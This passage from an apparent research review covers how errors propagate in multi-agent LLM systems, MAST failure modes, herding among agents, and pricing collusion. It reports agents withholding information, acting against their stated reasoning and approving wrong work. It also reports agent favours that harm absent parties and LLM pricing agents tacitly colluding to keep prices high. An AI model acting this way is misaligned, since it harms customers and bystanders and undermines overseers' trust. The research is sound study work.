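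Checks at every hand-off still reduced the share of wrong figures that reached the final report from 60.7% to 16.2%. They also raised the number of reports free of inserted errors from 26 to 96 out of 140. The first check alone caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught only slightly more, 76.9%. Singh and Pawar therefore advise teams with limited resources to prioritize checking the first hand-off.

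Two features of the experiment favoured that result. First, Singh and Pawar put every error in just before the first check, so it had a chance to catch all of them. It would have run too early to catch a mistake in the analyst's calculations. Second, they compared their three checks with a single check at the end that could only flag errors, not correct them or send the report back, so it had little chance to reduce the number of errors. It left 58.4% of the wrong figures in place, and Singh and Pawar concluded that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. A final check that could return a report might do much better, since the number check could still flag 67.1% of the errors at that stage in the first experiment.

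Even without this comparison, there is a case for checking early. An early check stops an error before other agents build on it, and a raw figure is easier to compare with its source than a paragraph about cost pressures. The check needs a reliable source, which Singh and Pawar had because they used questions with known answers.

### Corrections and instructions that get lost

The same experiment gives some evidence of how well agents follow instructions that come with a hand-off. For 266 errors, a check caught the wrong figure and added a note with the corrected value and an instruction for the next agent to use it. In 87 of those cases, about a third, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent did not carry the right one forward, which left a gap in the report.

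DELEGATE-52 has a similar result for instructions that a model receives directly. GPT 5.4 reviewed 12,409 edits and judged that the models had carried out only part of the instruction in 16.7% of them. The rate in normal use may be lower, because Laban and colleagues deliberately included many edits that had gone badly.

In both experiments the instruction arrived, but an orchestrator that summarises a request for a sub-agent can also leave part of it out. Suppose a manager asks for a hotel room near the station, for less than $150, with free cancellation. The orchestrator's message to the booking agent mentions the station and the price but not the cancellation. The booking agent finds a cheap room nearby that cannot be cancelled, and reports success. Checking the booking against the orchestrator's message would not reveal the problem, because the agent followed every instruction it received.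 Someone would have to compare the booking with the manager's original request.

An omission of this kind is harder to catch than a wrong number. A program can compare a wrong cost figure with the filing, but a missing condition leaves no text to check. Later agents are also unlikely to restore the condition if they never see the original request.

Neither experiment shows how often a condition gets lost in a hand-off in this way. Laban and colleagues gave every session its full instruction, and Singh and Pawar gave each agent a fixed role. To measure this, researchers would have to give the first agent a request with several conditions, let each agent write the instructions for the next, and record where each condition disappears.

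### A chain that seemed to improve its answers

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) obtained a more favourable result. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. The researchers asked chains of agents about ten subjects, such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The study design includes chains of up to seven agents, and the main experiment compares 250 chains of two agents with 250 chains of three.

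Jamshidi and colleagues split every answer into single claims and scored each one for hallucination, from 0 (least) to 1 (most), by comparing it with reference facts and asking a language model to judge it. The average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two agents and from 0.422 to 0.272 in chains of three.

Some of that improvement came with a loss of true content. In the chains of three, a separate measure of factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. When Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next, they found that 54.6% of the transitions corrected or weakened a hallucination and 7.3% made one worse. In another 15.2%, the next agent deleted a claim or "overcorrected" it, meaning it distorted or removed something true. An agent can lower its hallucination score by saying less, even if it leaves out facts the reader needs.

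A more serious problem with crediting the chain for the improvement is that the models' order may not have varied. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always worked first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct third. LLaMA's average score, for example, matches the average for third place to six decimal places. The answers may have improved because later agents had earlier answers to work from, or because LLaMA tends to score better on this measure in any position. Separating these explanations would require running the models in different orders.

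One comparison suggests that both explanations are partly true. A single model that revised its own answer scored 0.371, compared with 0.418 for a model that answered once. This improvement is about a third of the difference between the single answer and the full chain of three. Revision alone seems to help, but the choice of models could account for most of the chain's improvement.

### Whether longer chains are worse

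The three studies appear to disagree about how the length of a chain affects errors. DELEGATE-52 shows steady losses, *Hallucination Cascade* shows fewer hallucinations after three agents than after two, and Singh and Pawar expect longer chains to let more errors through. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the later steps had to work with.

A document in DELEGATE-52 starts out perfect, so a chain can only preserve or damage it. The answers in *Hallucination Cascade* started with faults, and every agent could go back to the original question. Singh and Pawar's chain also started with faults, but its later agents had no sources, so without a check they could drop a wrong figure but had no good way to find the right one. This suggests that an extra step is more likely to help if it has independent access to the request or the source, and more likely to do harm if it only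 rewrites what it receives.

Singh and Pawar predict that more than 60.7% of wrong figures would survive a chain of six agents without checks, but in their experiment with a four-agent chain, the share still present fell at every stage. The remaining errors became harder to recognise as the chain got longer. A longer chain could therefore produce a report with fewer wrong figures that are harder for the reader to find.

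## Experiments on teams with an orchestrator and sub-agents

In a chain, each agent works with whatever the previous one produced, whereas an orchestrator reads several sub-agents' results and can compare them or send work back. This gives it a chance to catch mistakes, but dividing a task also adds hand-offs where new mistakes can enter. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested the net effect in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The figures below come from the paper's April 2026 revision.

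### Four ways to arrange a team

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, three agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns work to three sub-agents and reviews what they return, for up to five rounds.
- In a decentralised team, three agents read one another's answers and debate them for three rounds.
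- In a hybrid team, an orchestrator directs the sub-agents, but they can also exchange some messages directly.

The experiments covered all five arrangements, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Anthropic withdrew one of the models before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations instead of 270. The prompts and tools were the same throughout.

Kim and colleagues also tried to give every arrangement the same amount of computation, an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt, but they probably did not fully succeed. They limited the single agent to 10 passes through its loop, while the three sub-agents in a centralised team could make up to 45 between them. The single agent also achieved about three times as many successes per token as the centralised team, although their success rates were almost equal. With equal budgets, their successes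 per token would have been close too. If the teams did use more computation, the results probably understate their losses to the single agent and overstate their gains.

### When a team helped

The table shows the average success rates of the single agent and two of the teams.

| Benchmark tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about company finances | 35% | 55% | 63% |
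| Office tasks such as email and scheduling | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Research on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Tasks at a computer's command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |

The largest gain was 80.8%, for the centralised team on finance, and the largest loss was 70.0%, for the independent team in Minecraft. Both figures are relative to the single agent's success rate. In absolute terms, the gain was 28 percentage points and the loss was 40. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%. The results in the last two rows are the least certain because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks there.

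Records of the runs suggest that the results differ so much because some tasks divide more naturally than others. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. In a centralised team, one sub-agent looked up the recipe, another checked the available materials and a third did the crafting. The lookup took no time and every agent could already see the materials, so the team used much of its budget on messages about a job that needed only one agent. For a finance question, by contrast, one sub-agent can read company filings while another reads the news and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings.

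Using teams also changed the kinds of error that occurred. Agents sometimes omitted context, meaning they failed to use something established earlier, such as a condition in the original request. The rate of these omissions was between 15.8% and 25.2% in the baseline runs and 8.3% in centralised teams, so an orchestrator may help with the lost conditions described in the previous section. But teams whose members communicate can also misread messages or assign the same job twice. The rate of these coordination failures was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which have the most channels to keep consistent.

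It is less clear whether the orchestrator or the sub-agents should get the stronger model. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, a planted false notice spread furthest when it started with the orchestrator, which suggests protecting it, but spreading a false notice tests something different from ordinary ability. Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams did slightly better when the sub-agents had the stronger model, but only by 2 to 5 percentage points on 100 web-research questions.

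### Two measures of amplified errors

In the study's most quoted figures, independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong results, because the single agent failed on about 53% of tasks. Even a team that failed on every task would have had less than twice as many failures.

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level measures. Kim and colleagues analysed the tokens in traces, the records of runs, to estimate how much extra computation coordination failures caused. Their task-level measure compares results by dividing the share of tasks that a team fails by the share that a single agent fails. They put this ratio at only about 1.1 to 1.3.

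The average success rates they publish imply even lower ratios:

| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification | Tasks failed | Task-level ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |

These averages seem to leave out the software and command-line benchmarks. Including them gives ratios of about 1.14 for independent teams and 1.03 for centralised ones, both still close to 1.

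The trace-level figure for independent teams is hard to interpret because these teams score highest on a measure of work caused by coordination failures, even though their members never communicate and so the study records no such failures for them. In a separate check of factual errors, independent teams made only 4.6% more errors than a single agent, while the other teams made 22.7% fewer on average. The evidence supports including a step that compares the agents' answers, but it doesn't show that leaving this step out multiplies wrong results by 17.

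### How much the regression explains

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to all 260 configurations. It predicts success from the model's ability, the number of tools and agents, and measures of coordination such as the trace-level figure, which had no detectable effect of its own.

The equation's fit is weak. It accounted for about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). A simpler equation with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. The coordination measures and their interactions, which required 16 extra parameters, therefore added almost nothing. Replacing the general ability score with one based on the benchmarks themselves raised R² to 0.413.

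The equation ranks arrangements better than it predicts success rates. It identified the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing, but those configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. When Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on web research, the equation wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid team would do best.

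Their recommendation to be wary of teams once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks should also be treated with caution. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistic they cite for it only shows that tasks which are easier for one agent are also easier for teams. The term in their equation that measures whether extra agents help less on easier tasks loses statistical significance once the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The 45% threshold may still be a sensible starting point for developers running their own tests.

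### Predicting a team's response from its members

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies error propagation more directly, by feeding a team bad information and measuring how each agent responds. Its model, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), estimates each agent's response separately, whereas Xie and colleagues' adoption equation gives every agent the same chance of accepting a false claim.

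Yu and colleagues run a team twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error inserted. A language model then compares the two runs at every agent's input and output. It scores the differences from 0 to 1 in four respects: factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and relevance to the task. From many such pairs, they fit two equations for each agent:

x_in = A f

x_out = M x_in

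Here f lists the changes in everything the agent receives from the original source and from other agents. The table of numbers A describes how those changes combine into a change in the agent's input, x_in. The table M describes how the agent turns the input change into a change in its output, x_out. Because M covers all four respects at once, a factual error in the input can predict, say, an irrelevant passage in the output.

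REPA predicts the team's response by starting with the size of the inserted change and working through the agents in the order they run. Each predicted output becomes part of the next agent's input. If agents exchange several rounds of messages, each round counts as a new step. The method needs no measurements from the later agents in the run being predicted.

In an invented example with one kind of error, a researcher agent receives a source with a change of size 0.8 and passes on half of it, 0.4. Two analyst agents each read the researcher's output and pass on half of that, 0.2. The writer agent's input gives each analyst a weight of 0.5, so its input changes by 0.2. The writer passes on 60% of that, so the predicted change in the final report is 0.12. If the writer also reads the bad source directly, with a weight of 0.5, its input changes by a further 0.4, and the predicted change in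 the report triples to 0.36.

Yu and colleagues found a similar contrast in real teams. They tested six team structures, each with three of Alibaba's Qwen models, on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. A factual error in the input shared by all the agents lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while the same kind of error given to one agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. Agents that read the same bad source can't correct one another, like the checkers with shared blind spots in the section on mathematical models. The largest model was the most accurate when the input had no errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was wrong.

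REPA was good at ranking conditions by how strongly teams would respond. Its predicted order had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured order, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. An equation that predicted the final output from the inserted change, without modeling the agents in between, reached 0.47. REPA was hardly better than this equation at predicting the size of the response, with an average error of 0.23 compared with 0.25. It could therefore help a developer choose the less sensitive of two designs, but it gives a poor estimate of how much the final answer will change. It also predicts changes in content rather than how often the team will fail.

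Yu and colleagues built ErrPropBench-10 to test whether the method works on other subjects. It has 1,500 questions in ten settings. Seven settings cover subjects such as DNA, the Roman Empire and blockchain, and the other three use existing sets of questions that require several facts to answer. The rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. The average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49, so in some settings the predicted sizes were far off even if their order was roughly right.

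All these scores depend on the language model that compares the runs. In a separate check, its judgments agreed well with those of two stronger models on changes in factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), less well on hallucination (0.60), and even less well on the other two aspects. The prediction results use an earlier scoring procedure that this check did not cover.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

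Researchers can insert errors to see how a team handles a known fault, but they have to examine ordinary runs to learn which faults occur naturally. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined ordinary runs of seven popular multi-agent systems, including ChatDev, which simulates a software company.

Cemri and colleagues began with 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Expert annotators read them and built a list of categories from what they saw. Three annotators then labelled the same traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions until their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then had OpenAI's o1 model label more than 1,600 traces. Its agreement with the human annotators was 0.77.

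The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure mode | Share of failures found |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps already completed | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the agent's assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting differently from the stated reasoning | 13.2% |
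| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation unexpectedly | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | under 1% |
| Verification | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending the task too early | 6.2% |

System design accounts for about 44% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32% and verification for 24%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) instead gives 42%, 37% and 21%, from an earlier analysis of about 200 traces in which the first group was called "specification issues".

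The boundaries between the groups are debatable. The largest item under misalignment between agents is an agent reasoning correctly and then doing something else, which could also happen to an agent working alone. Moving it elsewhere would reduce that group from 32% to 19%. Classifying failures under "system design" also doesn't prove that a better design would remove them. Cemri and colleagues clarified the agents' roles in ChatDev, which raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. Letting the agents repeat their work until a reviewing agent was satisfied raised it to 40.6%, but most of the tasks still failed.

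The labels may also depend on the model that assigns them. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, gave several judge models the same answers and definitions of failure, but the judges disagreed about the detailed causes. They saw only the final answers. The problem may be smaller in Cemri and colleagues' data, because their judge read the whole trace.

Cemri and colleagues found the same failure modes in successful runs, so a failure mode doesn't necessarily make a run fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied their taxonomy to agents running on three newer models and compared how often each mode appeared in failed and successful runs. Incorrect checking showed the largest gap with every model. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B.

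Part of that gap follows from the definition, since approving a wrong final answer counts as an incorrect check in a failed run, whatever caused the original mistake. The result still shows that many agents approved wrong work when they could have stopped it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a forecasting example in which later agents in a sequence settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier agents had found any real evidence.

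### A login that needed a phone number

One of Cemri and colleagues' traces shows how a small omission can stop a whole team of agents. They built the system on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A supervisor agent receives the user's request and holds the user's personal details, including passwords. Each app has its own agent, which can read that app's documentation and is instructed to ask the supervisor when something is unclear.

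In this run, the supervisor needed information from the user's phone app. It told the phone agent to log in with the user's email address as the username. The phone agent read the documentation, which gave the phone number as the correct username, but it tried the email address anyway and the login failed. The phone agent did not tell the supervisor which kind of username the app required, and the supervisor did not ask what was wrong with the login details. After several more exchanges, the supervisor marked the task as failed.

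The supervisor had the phone number, and the phone agent knew that the app required one, so a one-sentence message from either agent could have solved the problem. A login error message that included the expected format could also have solved it. The supervisor's record would show only failed logins, so someone who read only that record might conclude that the password was wrong.

Cemri and colleagues use this run to illustrate withheld information, the rarest of their 14 failure modes. It may be more common than the table suggests, because a judge can notice it only if the trace shows that an agent had the missing information. Here the phone agent had opened the documentation, so the omission was visible.

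### Agents that work for different people

MAST describes failures in teams whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares these with failures among agents that have separate principals and hold private information. Three of MAST's failure modes, repeated steps, lost conversation history and restarted conversations, have no counterpart among agents with separate principals. These three modes make up about 21% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues found, so the shares they reported would not carry over to agents from different organisations.

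Other modes change meaning when there is more than one principal. An agent that doesn't reveal the highest price its principal would pay is withholding information from the other agents, but its principal would probably want that. The same act can serve one principal and fail another, so a judge can't label it without knowing whom each agent works for.

Favours between agents can harm people who have no agent in the exchange. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, found that agents with separate tasks did one another favours. In tasks built with a possible side effect, 43.7% of the completed favours harmed an absent party.

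## Experiments on populations of agents that react to one another

Agents can also influence one another without exchanging tasks, messages or favours. If each agent's output is visible to the others, such as a price or a recommendation count, every agent responds to conditions that the others helped to create. The two booksellers' programs on Amazon did this with fixed rules, and trading programs did it on a much larger scale in the "flash crash" of US share prices in 2010. Language models have no fixed rule that a researcher could read, so researchers have to run many of them together to find out how they affect one another.

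### Forty-eight unfamiliar songs

In the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts placed people in parallel online markets that offered the same 48 unfamiliar songs. When people could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, the songs' success became more unequal and harder to predict. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted this experiment for language models.

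Each agent received a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. It read the 48 titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Hashemi and colleagues generated new songs for the experiment, so the models were unlikely to have learned from their training data which ones were popular.

For each of 13 models, they ran 17 separate populations, or "worlds":

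- In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw no recommendation counts.
- In eight worlds with weak influence, 720 agents each saw the current counts beside the titles, which appeared in random order.
- In eight worlds with strong influence, 720 agents each saw the counts and a list with the most recommended songs at the top.

There were 168,480 agents in all. In every world, all songs started with a count of zero, and each recommendation raised a song's count before the next agent's turn. The prompts contained no instruction to follow earlier choices.

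### Measuring a herd

The first measure, divergence, compares each song's share of the recommendations in the independent world with its share in a world where agents saw counts. If a song's share is p with counts and q without them, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all songs.

Suppose there are only two songs, A and B, and agents split evenly between them when they see no counts. In a world with counts, A gets 80% of the recommendations. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It would be zero if the split were even.

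Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds with the same set-up. If B gets 80% in a second world, the divergence there is also 0.19, but each song's share differs by 60 percentage points between the two worlds, so the unpredictability is 0.6. If A had won by the same margin in both worlds, the divergence would still be 0.19 but the unpredictability would be zero. High unpredictability means the winner depends on what happened to come first.

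With 48 songs, unpredictability can be at most about 0.042, which would require that no two worlds share a recommended song. Across the models, it averaged 0.003 without counts and 0.024 under strong influence, more than half the maximum.

### Early luck and later success

On average, the models' divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The ratio is smaller under strong influence because ranking the songs by popularity increased divergence more among people than among the models. People, unlike most of the models, tended to choose songs near the top of a list even when its order was random.

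Hashemi and colleagues tested how much the early choices mattered by comparing two predictors of a song's success: its share in the independent world and its share among the first 30 agents in its own world. The table gives the average correlations, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.

| Population | Independent world, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Independent world, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
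|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Five reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Eight other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

Under strong influence, the first 30 agents predicted later choices better than the 1,440 agents in the independent world did, for all 13 models. Shared taste does not fully explain this. Agents that run on the same model have similar tastes, so the first 30 would predict later choices to some extent even if no agent saw any counts, but if taste were the only cause, the independent world should predict them at least as well. The extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, for which the first 30 agents predicted the later shares almost perfectly (0.998) and the independent world hardly predicted them (0.118).

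More capable models herded less. The non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence, and GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people. The averages of nine and four times are therefore a poor guide to the best models. Newer models may herd even less on a task this simple, although Hashemi and colleagues warn that harder tasks, direct communication or rewards for agreement could increase herding again.

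A herd can also correct itself. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with visible counts, choices were closer to the independent ranking in the second half than in the first. The models' choices sometimes moved closer to that ranking and sometimes further from it, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Some models had strayed so little that they had little to correct, and longer runs might have shown more correction.

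Letting agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four did reduce herding. Average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell for every model. An agent can't recommend a song it never opened, so when it can open only a few, the counts can affect both which songs it reads and how it judges them. The same could happen when an agent shortlists job applicants or research papers and then assesses only the shortlist.

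The comparison with people is only qualitative, because the songs were different and people listened to the music and decided whether to download it, whereas the agents read lyrics and decided whether to recommend them. Each population ran on a single model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture of models would herd less. There is also no correct answer to which song is best. Following earlier recommendations can be sensible if they carry information, but here most came from agents that had seen the same counts.

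### Conventions that nobody chose

Songs differ in quality, so a herd's choices can be compared with what agents choose alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), agents instead had to agree on a letter of the alphabet, and no letter was better than another. In each round, two agents out of 24 met at random and each named a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five meetings, and its prompt did not mention a wider population.

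With all four models tested, the agents nevertheless settled on a single letter. With three of the models, this took no more than about 15 rounds per agent, and groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. A standard mathematical model of such games predicts this agreement. The more interesting result is that agents settled on some letters much more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference in an agent's first choice.

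Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how this happens in a game with two letters, Q and M, played by Llama 3.1. Agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After one meeting, agents almost always kept their letter if it had matched their partner's and switched if it had not. The overall split stayed even. The bias appeared at the third choice, when M's share rose to 56.3%.

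The group settled on M because agents responded unevenly to mirror-image histories. Agents that played M when their partner played Q, then switched to Q when their next partner played M, returned to M 84.8% of the time. Agents with the opposite history returned to Q only 45.1% of the time, although the two rates would match if agents treated the letters alike. Each choice of M makes later agents a little more likely to encounter it, and eventually the whole group uses it.

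The bias is therefore not quite a property of the group alone, because a tester could find it in one agent by supplying the right two-meeting history. Checking only the agent's first choice would miss it, and the number of possible histories grows quickly with each meeting. The bias can also undo an established convention. Llama 3.1 groups that had all settled on Q drifted to M without any outside influence.

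Barrie and Törnberg argued that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that every model they asked described the game as having two players and gave repeating the first matching letter as the best strategy. If agents had rigidly done this, different pairs would have stuck to different letters and the population would never have agreed. The drift from Q to M is also hard to explain by memorisation, since the standard advice once everyone agrees is to keep the same letter. The reply doesn't rule out every influence of training, but nobody chose the winning letter, whether or not training played a part.

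### Programs that learn not to undercut

Pricing programs can reach prices above the competitive level, which cost customers more, even though no person designed the programs to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that this is usually called *autonomous algorithmic collusion*. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed in simulations that fairly simple programs can do this by trial and error.

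They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each action has proved in each situation. Here an action was one of 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices that two competing firms had charged in the previous round. Each program's table therefore had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After every round, the program updated the entry it had just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the new situation)

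The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest value in the table.

Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price, was about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would have charged about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured success by how far profits rose from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%). The programs reached 70% to 90%, depending on their settings. With one typical group of settings, two firms reached 85%, three firms 64% and four firms 56%.

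High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program might have failed to find a better price. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program then cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, and prices usually climbed back within five to seven rounds. No programmer had written this punishment, which reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3% to 4% on average. Programs that could not remember past prices, or that gave future profits no weight, stayed close to competitive profits, so the high prices depended on the punishment.

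The most common objection is that this learning takes too long. With mid-range settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or nearly 20 months at one price change a minute. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but note that prices began to rise much earlier. Critics also object that a competitor could exploit such programs. In the simulations, the programs left little room for this once they had finished learning, but a real firm's program would have to complete that learning first.

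### Language models get there faster

A language model is already trained, so it does not need the long learning period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in nearly the same simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent received the last 100 rounds of prices along with its own sales and profits, and could write notes for its next turn. Neither agent was told that its competitor was a program, and the two could communicate only through prices.

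Fish and colleagues told both agents to make maximising the user's long-run profit their top priority, and compared two versions of the rest of the instructions. One repeated that the agent should not do anything that undermined profitability. The other reminded it that pricing below a competitor usually sells more of the product. Over 21 runs of each version, both led to prices above the competitive level, but the version that stressed profit led to higher prices and brought the firms' combined profit close to what a monopolist would earn. A business owner could easily choose either wording without expecting this difference.

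In some runs, prices rose above the monopoly level, beyond which further increases lower the firms' combined profit. Skilful coordination therefore cannot fully explain the high prices.

Fish and colleagues looked for a cause in the agents' written plans, some of which warned against starting a price war. They rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's notes with such a warning and let it set the price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by 0.038, so the content of the notes affected prices, beyond any effect of deleting the old ones. The effect of the plans may be larger than these figures suggest, since some of the original plans already favoured high prices.

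The evidence that agents punish price cuts is weaker than in the Q-learning study. A competitor's price cut of $1 was associated with a cut of about 10 cents in the agent's next price under the instructions that stressed profit, and about 2 cents under the other instructions. Responses this small might not deter competitors from cutting prices. The agents may have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war that their competitor was unlikely to start.

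Fish and colleagues have answered several objections in later versions of the paper. GPT-5.2 gave results similar to those of the older GPT-4. The results also persisted when demand varied at random, when the firms differed and when they used different pricing agents. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) focuses on this last case. The market is still simple, and the researchers leave more realistic markets and other time horizons to future work. Their ban on communication between agents probably makes the results conservative. They cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models that could communicate did so to collude.

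Another objection is that telling an agent to maximise long-run profit nearly amounts to ordering it to keep prices high, in which case high prices may not be an unintended outcome. But a shop owner may want profit without wanting collusion, and asking the model may not help. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead them to collude, it answered no. As with the 60-second interval in the refund example, the prompt and the prices would not show whether the owner had chosen the wording to keep prices high.

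### Petrol stations in Germany

Real markets have more sellers, changing costs and customers who can go elsewhere. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations must report their prices publicly, so researchers and competing programs can follow every change.

No public record lists which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour. They looked at how often a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017.

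Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's support for the software makes its stations more likely to adopt it, whatever the conditions at each one.

Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, report that adoption raised margins by about 15%. In areas with only two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where all of them adopted, compared with areas where none did. A margin is the gap between a station's price and its costs, so the price at the pump rose by a much smaller percentage. An earlier working paper by Assad and colleagues put the overall rise in margins at 9%, and at 28% in areas with two stations that both adopted, so the estimated effect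 depends noticeably on the data and method.

The pattern across stations is more informative than the exact size of the increase in margins. Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors, although they should have if the software were simply better at judging what drivers would pay. In areas with two or three stations, margins did not rise when only some of the stations adopted the software. Where all had adopted it, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This response resembles the punishment in the simulations and makes undercutting less worthwhile.

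The effect seems smaller than in the simulations, though the two are hard to compare. In Calvano and colleagues' market, moving from the competitive to the monopoly price would roughly double the margin.

The petrol study can't show what the programs had learned. Competing stations may also have bought the same product, and its design might explain the higher margins even if separate programs hadn't learned to react to one another. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities find out who uses which software. They know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the firms involved.

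More recent evidence covers a wider range of businesses but leaves the cause less clear. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang and others in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than other firms. Softer competition could explain this, but so could better demand forecasts or more precise pricing for different customers. Some airlines and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have started to use generative AI for pricing, but there seems to be no study yet of how language models that set prices in a real market affect one another.

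## Official investigations of failures in older automated systems

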